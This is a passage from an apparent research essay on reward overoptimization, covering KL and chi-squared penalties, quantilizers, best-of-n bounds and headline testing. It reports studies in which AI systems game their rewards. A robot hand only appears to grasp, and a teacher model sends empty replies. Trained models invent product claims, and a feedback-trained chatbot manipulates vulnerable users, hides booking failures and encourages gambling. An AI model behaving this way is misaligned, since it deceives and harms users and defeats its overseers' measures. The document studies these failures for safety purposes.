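The penalty itself did little to improve the true score. When Gao and colleagues tried several values of β, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved. A larger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, which had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no higher true scores. The team therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warned that the result might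 be sensitive to training settings. They used PPO, a common training algorithm that also limits how far the model moves in each update. For reasons they didn't know, this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

Early stopping is still useful. Without a penalty, each extra round of training can push the model further from where it started, whereas a fixed β gives training a point to converge to. But the developer has to find where true quality peaks, which requires some measure of it. A developer who sets β by the proxy score will set it too low.

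These experiments also treated the gold-standard model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out raters' labeling errors, such as choosing an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a false answer fools the raters, a reward model trained on their choices will score it highly, and an experiment that uses that model as the gold standard will count the answer as good. The curves show how far a developer can trust a copy of the raters' judgment, but not how often the raters are deceived.

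### Newer measurements

In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues applied the same design to choosing answers after training. Their method, *soft best-of-n*, draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The multiplier λ has the same effect as 1/β. When λ is zero, all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and when it is very high, the top-scoring answer is almost always picked.

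The experiments applied small proxies to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When true quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ kept it at the peak. With some proxies, any selection made the answers worse, so the best λ was zero.

Finding the right λ involves checking whether, among the answers the method currently favors, those with higher scores are still better. When they aren't, further selection stops improving the answers. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in true reward once n reached roughly 50. But tuning requires true scores for a sample of answers. A company could get them by having experts check a few hundred answers for accuracy, and much of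 the protection would come from this outside check.

The right amount of selection also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, more divergence brings more risk and no more benefit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 extra nats. A hundredfold increase, from 3,000 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by about a quarter if every comparison were relevant to every question.

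The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation across their tests and fitted far better than formulas in which the gain rises in proportion to M or its square root. But with the smallest proxy, they couldn't distinguish it statistically from a formula that uses ln M without the square root. They chose among or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, rather than training a language model against the proxies, and they used no human labels.

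### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the score can become meaningless even when a small KL divergence suggests that the model has hardly changed. They treat the score as true utility plus error and ask how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, extreme values are far rarer.

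If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some model reaches that score within that divergence. If the heavy tail comes entirely from error in the score and true utility is light-tailed, average utility approaches the reference model's level as the divergence approaches zero, even if the average score rises without limit.

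Such a model gives a few answers with enormous scores and otherwise behaves as before. In the table, the reference model's chance of a score above t is either 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed). The trained model scores above t with probability 10/t, which raises its average score by at least 10.

| Score threshold t | Share of answers above t after training | KL if heavy-tailed | KL if light-tailed |
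|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.00 |

When scores have heavy tails, a model can achieve the same gain with a smaller KL penalty by using rarer, higher-scoring answers, because the scores grow faster than the rarity adds to the penalty. This doesn't work with light tails. A chatbot matching the last row would give one extremely overrated answer in 10,000, and its KL divergence would be close to zero.

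The theorem shows only that such models exist. Training might not produce them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would keep growing. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to hit a target. Once a few extreme answers dominate the average score, a model under a fixed cap gains more from making those answers more extreme than from improving the rest.

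If the error is light-tailed, the average true utility of the best penalized model grows without limit as β approaches zero. This holds if utility has no upper bound and is independent of the error, meaning that how good an answer is doesn't help predict how wrong its score is. Gao and colleagues give a simple version for normal distributions, in which half of every extra point of score is true utility if utility and error vary equally.

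Misleading answers violate that condition, because the same false claim lowers the answer's value and raises the error in its score. In the cold-cure example, true value collapses at low β even though no score exceeds 3, so heavy tails are not the cause. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between utility and error explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

Selecting for a high proxy score can fail to produce high quality even when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. For example, a proxy might make errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. If those errors are large enough that nearly all the highest scores go to these answers, even extreme selection can't raise quality by more than about one standard deviation.

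To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 responses from a chatbot looked roughly normal, while the scores of random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its reference model and raise its average score by less than 0.03, so the trick in the table would not have worked. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the error is also light-tailed.

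Heavy tails are easier to rule out when the proxy has a maximum. A click rate can't exceed 100%, but revenue per user has no fixed maximum, so a few huge purchases could dominate a test.

### When the reference model imitates people

A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which is safe only if the reference model is safe. For language models, the reference is usually a system trained to predict what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a model close to such a predictor doesn't ensure that it will act like those people.

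A good predictor gives some probability to things people would never do, because their behavior in a new situation is uncertain. Suppose no doctor in a certain clinic would ever promise a cure within a day, but a model of those doctors gives the promise a probability of 0.1%. The model is still an excellent predictor, and the error hardly matters while the model is used only for prediction. Training on a reward can then raise that probability while incurring a modest KL penalty. The KL divergence from the real doctors' behavior would be infinite, because they never make the promise.

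Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once an unprecedented event occurs, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward lies within a limited KL divergence of the predictor. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

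They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because a low one stopped constraining the model once it found a rewarding strategy, while a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead set a strict limit on KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

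With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies also let more turns fit within the conversation's maximum length, so the neutral scores added up. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides were sending empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty replies only some of the time.

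Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues describe such a limit as fairly tight, but 10 nats still lets training make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. They doubt that real teachers go silent like this even that often.

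The evidence comes from a handful of training runs, and the strategy was unhelpful but not deceptive. Still, the experiment shows why developers should add up divergence over the whole conversation. A total of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only about 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible theory of how the trusted people behave. If the doctors never promise a cure under one plausible theory, the promise gets zero probability, and no finite KL budget permits it. When the theories differ too much, the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently for a language model, and it would work only if the trusted people actually avoid the behavior in question.

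### Chi-squared penalties

A less ambitious change is to penalize the model more heavily for making rare answers common, as the *chi-squared divergence* does. Both divergences use the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

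In the cold-cure example, always giving the misleading answer raises its probability from 0.1% to 100%, a factor of 1,000. The KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. If the misleading answer starts at 10%, the divergences are 2.3 and 9. A chi-squared penalty therefore adds most of its protection against answers that were rare before training.

A chi-squared penalty also works for many heavy-tailed scores. In the earlier table, KL falls toward zero as the answers become more extreme, but chi-squared rises from about 100,000 in the first row to 10 million in the last. In general, the increase in average score can't exceed √(chi-squared × the variance of scores under the reference model). This guarantee fails only if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite.

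Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* to prove a lower limit on how much training improves the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference model's behavior. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. The cold-cure example easily meets this assumption, with a correlation of about 0.88, because the reference model gives the misleading answer too rarely to affect the correlation much. A high correlation before training is therefore no reason to leave out the penalty.

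Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that the two models end up in, as well as their choices in each situation, because a small change in steering can put a car in a very different place. They tested this approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They report that a chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the size of the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes chi-squared for language models, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical.

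### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can also make the reward model more cautious instead of limiting the trained model's distance from the reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and use best-of-n to find the answers it rates most highly. They then retrain it to lower those answers' scores relative to the scores of a reference model's answers, while still requiring it to predict the raters' choices. The reward model can keep a score high only where the raters' comparisons support it. After many rounds, answers that scored highly because of a gap in the data should no longer do so.

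The cold-cure answer would appear only about 20 times among 10,000 pairs of answers from the reference model, so an ordinary reward model could easily overrate it.

On a standard summarization task, choosing by the pessimistic scores raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model with PPO and no KL penalty. It moved far from the reference model but still performed as well as or better than several leading methods, including one that uses chi-squared. So a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, and a penalty on it can exclude good models. But their theoretical guarantee covers only behavior that is well represented in the comparisons.

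Pessimism does not correct a falsehood that the raters believed. If they saw the promise of a cure many times and usually preferred it, the data support its high score, and a more cautious reward model will still score it highly. A chi-squared penalty at least discourages the answer if the reference model rarely gives it, but both remedies are weak if the reference model already gives it often.

### Current use of the penalty

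Researchers still treat the penalty as standard. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues described a limit on divergence from a reference model as the consensus approach to overoptimization. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for RLHF and for training in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. It notes that widely used algorithms only approximately optimize this objective. Neither paper surveys what AI companies do, and a shared objective is little evidence of how much the penalty constrains training in practice, because its weight, β, can be tiny or zero.

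A developer has less need for the penalty when a program can check the answer. A persuasive solution to a math problem gets no reward if the final number is wrong, so raters' false beliefs don't affect the score. A strong penalty could also keep the model from learning methods that its reference model rarely uses. But a program that checks only the final number gives full reward to a correct answer with a false explanation, and no program can check the answers to many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to take a supplement.

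## Quantilizers and constrained generators: limiting what may be chosen

A KL penalty limits the average change in a model's behavior, but a few answers can still become far more likely. A stricter rule limits each answer separately, for example by letting none become more than ten times as likely as it was before selection. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published a method with this property, which she called a *quantilizer*.

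### How a quantilizer chooses

An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. For headlines, this is the candidate pool of a trusted writer. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, of that distribution. With q at 10%, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what the writer would produce. With q at 100%, it imitates the writer, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

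*New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of an AI that trades stocks for profit without regard for whether it crashes the market. If human traders hardly ever do the things that cause crashes, a quantilizer based on human traders will rarely do them either.

The guarantee takes two steps to derive. The quantilizer never picks anything outside the top fraction, and it divides the probability of everything inside by q so that the total is still 1. For every action a, therefore,

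chance of picking a ≤ base chance of a ÷ q

Now give each action a harm of zero or more. Multiplying both sides by that harm and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The proof doesn't mention the score, so the guarantee holds however bad the proxy is.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is misleading. If q is 10%, at worst all the misleading candidates are in the top tenth and make up 1% of it, so the quantilizer picks a misleading candidate 1% of the time. If q is 0.1%, the top fraction might contain only misleading candidates, so the guarantee allows a rate of 100%. When misleading candidates are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at 0.1% whatever q is.

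Picking at random is safer than always picking the action at the 95th percentile, which would make one action certain however rare it had been. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, suggested choosing from actions between the 85th and 95th percentiles, where extreme actions might be less common. That band has the same tenfold guarantee as the top tenth, but its actions score lower.

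Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee, a result that Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a rule makes one action 50 times as likely and nobody knows which actions are harmful, all the harm could come from that action, and expected harm would rise fiftyfold. Keeping the increase to tenfold therefore requires that no action be made more than ten times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap. It starts with the best action, gives it as much probability as the cap allows, and works down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

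### A similar bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n has a cap as well. If a share p of the pool is misleading, n drafts contain n·p misleading ones on average. The winner can mislead only if at least one of the drafts does, and the chance of that can't exceed the average number, so

chance that the winner is misleading ≤ n·p

This bound holds however the experimenter picks the winner, even if they search the drafts for a falsehood. It also doesn't require the drafts to be independent. If later drafts are more likely to contain a falsehood, as may have happened when Upworthy's writers struggled to reach twenty-five headlines, the bound is the sum of each draft's chance of containing one.

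In the table, "worst case" means that the drafts are independent and any misleading draft beats every honest one. The winning draft is then misleading with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Variants (n) | Bound if 1 in 1,000 misleads | Worst case | Bound if 1 in 5 misleads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 60% | 49% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | Empty | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | Empty | 63% | Empty | Nearly 100% |

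The bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/p, because it then allows a rate of 100%. This takes 1,000 variants if one in 1,000 is misleading, but only five if one in five is. One of Credit Karma's two phrases was allegedly misleading, so the bound is uninformative at n = 2.

Best-of-ten and a 10% quantilizer have the same tenfold cap, but the quantilizer's pick is at the 95th percentile of the pool on average, compared with about the 91st for best-of-ten. A practical quantilizer could draw 100 drafts and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores, which keeps the cap and does almost as well. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler substitute that is almost as good. Best-of-ten looks sensible for a headline test, since testing 100 headlines would take ten times the traffic and gain about four percentile points.

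### A cap compared with an average

A 10% quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth ten times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference model is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But a model allowed 2.3 nats of divergence could use all of it to make misleading answers more likely. The table shows how common they could become under each limit if one in every 1,000 of the reference model's answers is misleading. Each limit is just loose enough to permit the 10% quantilizer.

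| Limit | Largest possible share of misleading answers |
|---|---|
| No answer more than 10 times as likely | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 43% |

The difference is even larger in the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, where a divergence of 0.002 nats was enough to make extreme answers 100 billion times as common. Capping the increase at ten times would have prevented this. A quantilizer also uses scores only to rank candidates, so a top-ranked candidate gains no extra probability from having an enormous score.

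KL divergence is one of the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to the largest probability ratios as their order increases. In the limit, only the largest ratio counts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* bounds the whole family for best-of-n, and the bound approaches ln n in that limit, which corresponds to the cap of n on the largest ratio.

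Later work on best-of-n has mostly used averages instead of caps. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) argues that earlier analyses related reward to KL divergence without guaranteeing good results when the reward model is wrong. Its alternative needs no further training of the model. It applies a chi-squared penalty while choosing among drafts, using rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each draft with some probability. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies soft best-of-n and bounds its KL divergence using the number of drafts and how strongly the method favors high scores. Soft best-of-n also obeys the n·p bound, because it always chooses one of the n drafts.

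### When the guarantee is worth little

A tenfold limit is useful only if ten times the base distribution's harm is tolerable. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post by Carey, explains why that can be a reasonable assumption. A teacher may forget to penalize some mistakes, but shouldn't forget the ones they often make themselves. In marketing, though, a misleading phrase can be common because nobody thinks of it as a mistake.

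The guarantee also covers only harm. Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 does hidden harm worth 1,000 points and another one in 1,000 does equal hidden good, so the two cancel out on average in the base. A 10% quantilizer might keep every harmful action and drop every good one, losing an average of ten points per choice. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can miss large harms but only limited benefits. If it can miss unlimited amounts of both, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

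Harm adds up when a quantilizer makes many choices. At a 1% rate, it sends about ten misleading messages in every 1,000, compared with one from the base. Harm that depends on a combination of choices can grow much faster. Suppose a trusted writer hints at loan approval in one email out of ten. One hint misleads nobody, but six in a row convince the reader that a lender has approved their loan. The writer would send six hints in a row one time in a million. If hints score highest, a 10% quantilizer that chooses each email separately will send six in a row every time.

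Applying the cap to whole campaigns would limit the six-hint campaign to one time in 100,000. But the system would then have to generate and rank complete campaigns, and it could adjust the third email after seeing the response to the second only if the plans it ranked included such adjustments. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a series of decisions, but it assumes that their costs are independent, which isn't true of the six emails.

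Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, but its task was to reach the finish quickly. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

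In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and the quantilizers beat it. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping game, when using the top 1% of the demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The paper's abstract overstates these results by saying that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey notes that a learned quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, so its results can fall short of the guarantee.

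### Objections and replies

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing a language model offers little advantage over using the model directly. A quantilizer becomes more capable by making unusual outputs more common, and those outputs have the least evidence of safety. It is also inefficient, since generating about 1,000 drafts provides only 6.9 nats of selection. One commenter replies that a quantilizer should be compared with an unrestricted optimizer instead. The quantilizer is the safer of the two if the base is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The same commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered drafts to avoid generating so many, but that model would only approximate the quantilizer and might exceed the cap.

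According to the post, developers may also be unable to find a base they trust. If they prompt a language model to write as a good person, it may imitate someone who only believes they are good. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because the mathematics assumes a trusted base without showing how to get one.

A system could also try to fill the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This fails if the base distribution is fixed, because each variation is weighted by the trusted source's probability of producing it. It would work if every item on a list had equal weight, so a company shouldn't let an advertiser submit 1,000 versions of one claim and count each as a separate draft.

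MIRI also considers the objection that a system that aims only for good enough results might hand its task to an unrestrained optimizer, which would easily achieve them. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the trusted source rarely would.

Commenters also differ on how hard quantilizers are to build. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks it shouldn't be hard to build one by sampling repeatedly from today's language models, but expects it to perform poorly. In the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organization, one reply says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. These views are compatible, because someone can sample 100 drafts and filter them without training a model to behave as though it had done so.

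### Steering headlines away from clickbait

A publisher without a trusted base can try to improve the pool by steering a language model while it writes. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) propose such a system in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*. They regard clickbait as the excessive use of legitimate techniques. For example, a question in a headline can express real uncertainty or imply something false.

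The system rewrites a neutral headline one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two small classifiers read the headline so far together with each possible next token. One estimates the probability that the result is clickbait, and the other looks for chosen techniques, such as a curiosity gap. The system then adjusts the language model's preferences:

adjusted score = log-probability + λ₊ × engagement − λ₋ × clickbait

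Raising λ₊ encourages the chosen techniques, and raising λ₋ discourages clickbait.

To train the classifiers, the researchers used real Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one as clickbait. Each rewrite exaggerated up to three techniques but was supposed to keep the facts. All the clickbait in the data is therefore synthetic, and some of it doesn't match its label. For example, one headline meant to use "lists or superlatives" contains neither.

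On held-out synthetic headlines, the clickbait classifier scored a clickbait headline above a neutral one more than 99% of the time (AUROC above 0.99). Aperstein and colleagues say this is expected with such controlled data. The classifier might also have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's writing from Reuters', since each supplied one of the two classes. The other classifier was less consistent, recognizing lists and curiosity gaps more reliably than sensationalism and ambiguous references.

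The evidence for the rewriting itself is five examples, each with λ₊ at 0.5 and λ₋ at either 0 or 1. In one, the clickbait penalty replaced "the unexpectedly icy waters of fiscal legislation" with the plainer "Washington's fiscal freeze". In another, the penalty seems to have made the wording worse. The version without the penalty says that a case involving Apple reveals a deepening divide on encryption policy, and the penalized version adds "Behind Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets".

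The researchers conclude that clickbait emerges when negative constraints are absent and isn't an inevitable result of optimizing for engagement, but five examples can't establish that. They left human ratings and click tests to future work, so nobody knows how much the penalty reduces clicks or whether readers find the restrained headlines more accurate.

The paper also aims to keep headlines faithful to their stories, but the formula has no term that compares the two. For example, a Reuters headline reports that Lockheed Martin won a $450 million Pentagon contract. The rewrite with the clickbait penalty leaves out the amount and includes the question "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" A false claim in plain language, such as an untrue "You're pre-approved," would be even harder for the system to catch, because the classifier learned to recognize exaggerated style from clickbait examples that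 were supposed to be factually sound.

The penalty also does not cap how much more common a headline can become. With one technique encouraged and the two weights at 0.5 and 1, steering can make a token at most e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely. Over a 12-token headline, these factors could multiply to a theoretical maximum of about 66 million, so gentle steering at each token does not guarantee a small change to the whole headline.

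### When a model writes the candidates

At Upworthy, people had limited time to write headlines, so the pool stayed small, and a typical test compared about four. A language model can write 1,000 drafts for little money, so the pool can grow 250-fold without anyone deciding to accept more risk. If one draft in 1,000 is misleading on average, a test of four has at most a 0.4% chance of publishing a misleading one. With 1,000 drafts, that maximum rises to 63%.

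Extra drafts matter less if the model repeats itself. If it can write only ten different headlines for a story, its thousandth draft adds almost nothing. But developers who want to select better drafts have a reason to make the model's output more varied, which removes this limit.

Traffic limits the number of variants too. At Upworthy's average of 3,569 showings per variant, testing 1,000 headlines would take about 3.6 million showings. A publisher could have a second model predict the clicks and test only the most promising drafts. In *LOLA*, such predictions were weak. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance at picking the winning headline in a test, GPT-4 picked it about 38% of the time, and a version of Llama 3 trained on Upworthy's results picked it 47% of the time.

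Even weak predictions can save traffic. The system in *LOLA* treats each prediction as if it were a small number of earlier showings. As results arrive, it directs real readers toward the headlines that look best. In simulations with Upworthy's data, it got 4% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test, depending on the amount of traffic.

A publisher that screens drafts this way has to count all of them in the n·p bound. If a model scores 1,000 drafts and readers see only the best four, n is still 1,000. When the predictor is close to guessing, the actual risk may be nearer to that of four random drafts. As predictors improve, the risk can rise toward the bound, even though the test looks the same to readers. Developers can also train the writing model on readers' responses, which changes the pool of drafts.

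With 1,000 drafts, the bound stays at 1% only if no more than one draft in 100,000 is misleading. To show this with 95% confidence, the publisher would have to check about 300,000 random drafts and find none misleading. The check would no longer apply once the publisher changed the model or its instructions. With the same effort, the publisher could read all 1,000 candidates for each of 300 stories.

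## Language models trained on audience response: instructions, filters and added rewards

Training a language model on the best of 1,000 drafts changes how it writes the next 1,000, whereas only selecting those drafts does not. If a false claim helped some drafts get selected, the trained model will make similar claims more often, and the next round of selection will start from a worse candidate pool. Researchers have tested three defenses during this kind of training on approval: an instruction to stay truthful, a filter on the training data, and extra rewards for helpfulness and safety.

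### An instruction to stay truthful

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty shoppers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the pitch most shoppers preferred, a method called *rejection fine-tuning*. In another version, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

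Every prompt told the model to be accurate. The sales prompt, for example, asked for a persuasive pitch "while staying true to the provided description". An instruction like this limits the candidate pool by making false drafts rarer, but it doesn't check the drafts the model writes. If a false draft wins, it becomes a training example of how to follow the instruction.

After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. It checked the pitches for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for numbers that didn't come from the source material. The table shows how often it found each problem, with the relative change in brackets.

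| Model and problem | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Llama, misrepresentation in pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Qwen, added numbers in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Llama, added numbers in speeches | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
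| Qwen, added numbers in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Llama, added numbers in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The problems became more common in every row except the last, where Llama's posts improved. Populist language in speeches and encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts also increased for both models.

Some of the large percentage increases reflect very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is about five more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. It also came with almost no gain in sales, since the trained model won only 50.08% of its contests with the untrained one. The increase in Qwen's posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, is too large to be chance.

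The paper's abstract pairs results from different models and methods. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both of those figures are for Llama, but for versions trained with different methods. In the version that gained 6.3% in sales, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

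Training a model on winning drafts can be riskier than just publishing them, as Qwen's posts show. Publishing the better of two drafts can at most double the share that is misleading, by the n·p bound. After training, Qwen's misleading share was 2.4 times its starting level, or 2.9 times when the model also learned from comments. The bound doesn't apply to what a model writes after training, because the model can generalize from the winning drafts.

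Some of the increase could also come from fine-tuning itself, since El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Including a model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have separated this effect from the effect of choosing drafts by audience response. They also did not test the models without the instruction to be truthful, so that instruction may have prevented many more false messages than the models still produced.

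### An audience that couldn't check the claims

The simulated shoppers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so a pitch faced no penalty for inventing details. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description never mentioned. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication. The simulated audience was also unusual, with biographies that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

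To check one of the gains with real people, the researchers showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. That is close to the result with simulated shoppers, so the training did make the pitches more appealing to people. However, the participants couldn't check the claims either, and the study didn't test whether they preferred false claims. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

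The measurements of deception are weaker. People agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 88 of 100 messages, but only ten of those messages were honest sales pitches. GPT-4o flagged none of the ten, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%, which would be enough to produce every flagged pitch in the table. For speeches and posts, GPT-4o looked only for numbers missing from the source, so it would have flagged a true figure from elsewhere and passed a false claim that contained no number.

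El and Zou also repeated the training with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in pitches again rose, by 18% on average, and populist language by 19%. But added numbers in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

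El and Zou trained each model on a single set of winners. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeated the selection and training until users' satisfaction stopped rising. In each round, a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B talked with simulated users, and another model rated the conversations from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second.

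Keeping only the top sixteenth of conversations applies up to 2.8 nats of selection per round. Some of that selection favors generous users rather than pleasing answers, because each conversation starts with a different user.

The researchers built four settings in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
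| Booking | Good news, when the booking system had failed | To hide the failure |
| Advice | An enjoyable experience after taking a risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

The original chatbot rarely did these things, apart from some cases in the advice setting, but it learned them within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

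Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding the chatbot for encouraging habits such as gambling, because it may seem unlikely that most people would. Notes in the chatbot's memory described these users as gullible or dependent, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the habits of the 2% and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

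The chatbot could learn which users were exploitable even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a later version, half the users were exploitable, and the only clue was whether they liked red or blue. The chatbot learned this distinction even faster. When the users' opening messages gave no clue, it used the rest of the conversation, and behaved harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.

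The researchers' forum post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of exploitable users in the data may matter more than their share of the population. If so, a larger service would be more exposed, because even a tiny minority would supply many examples.

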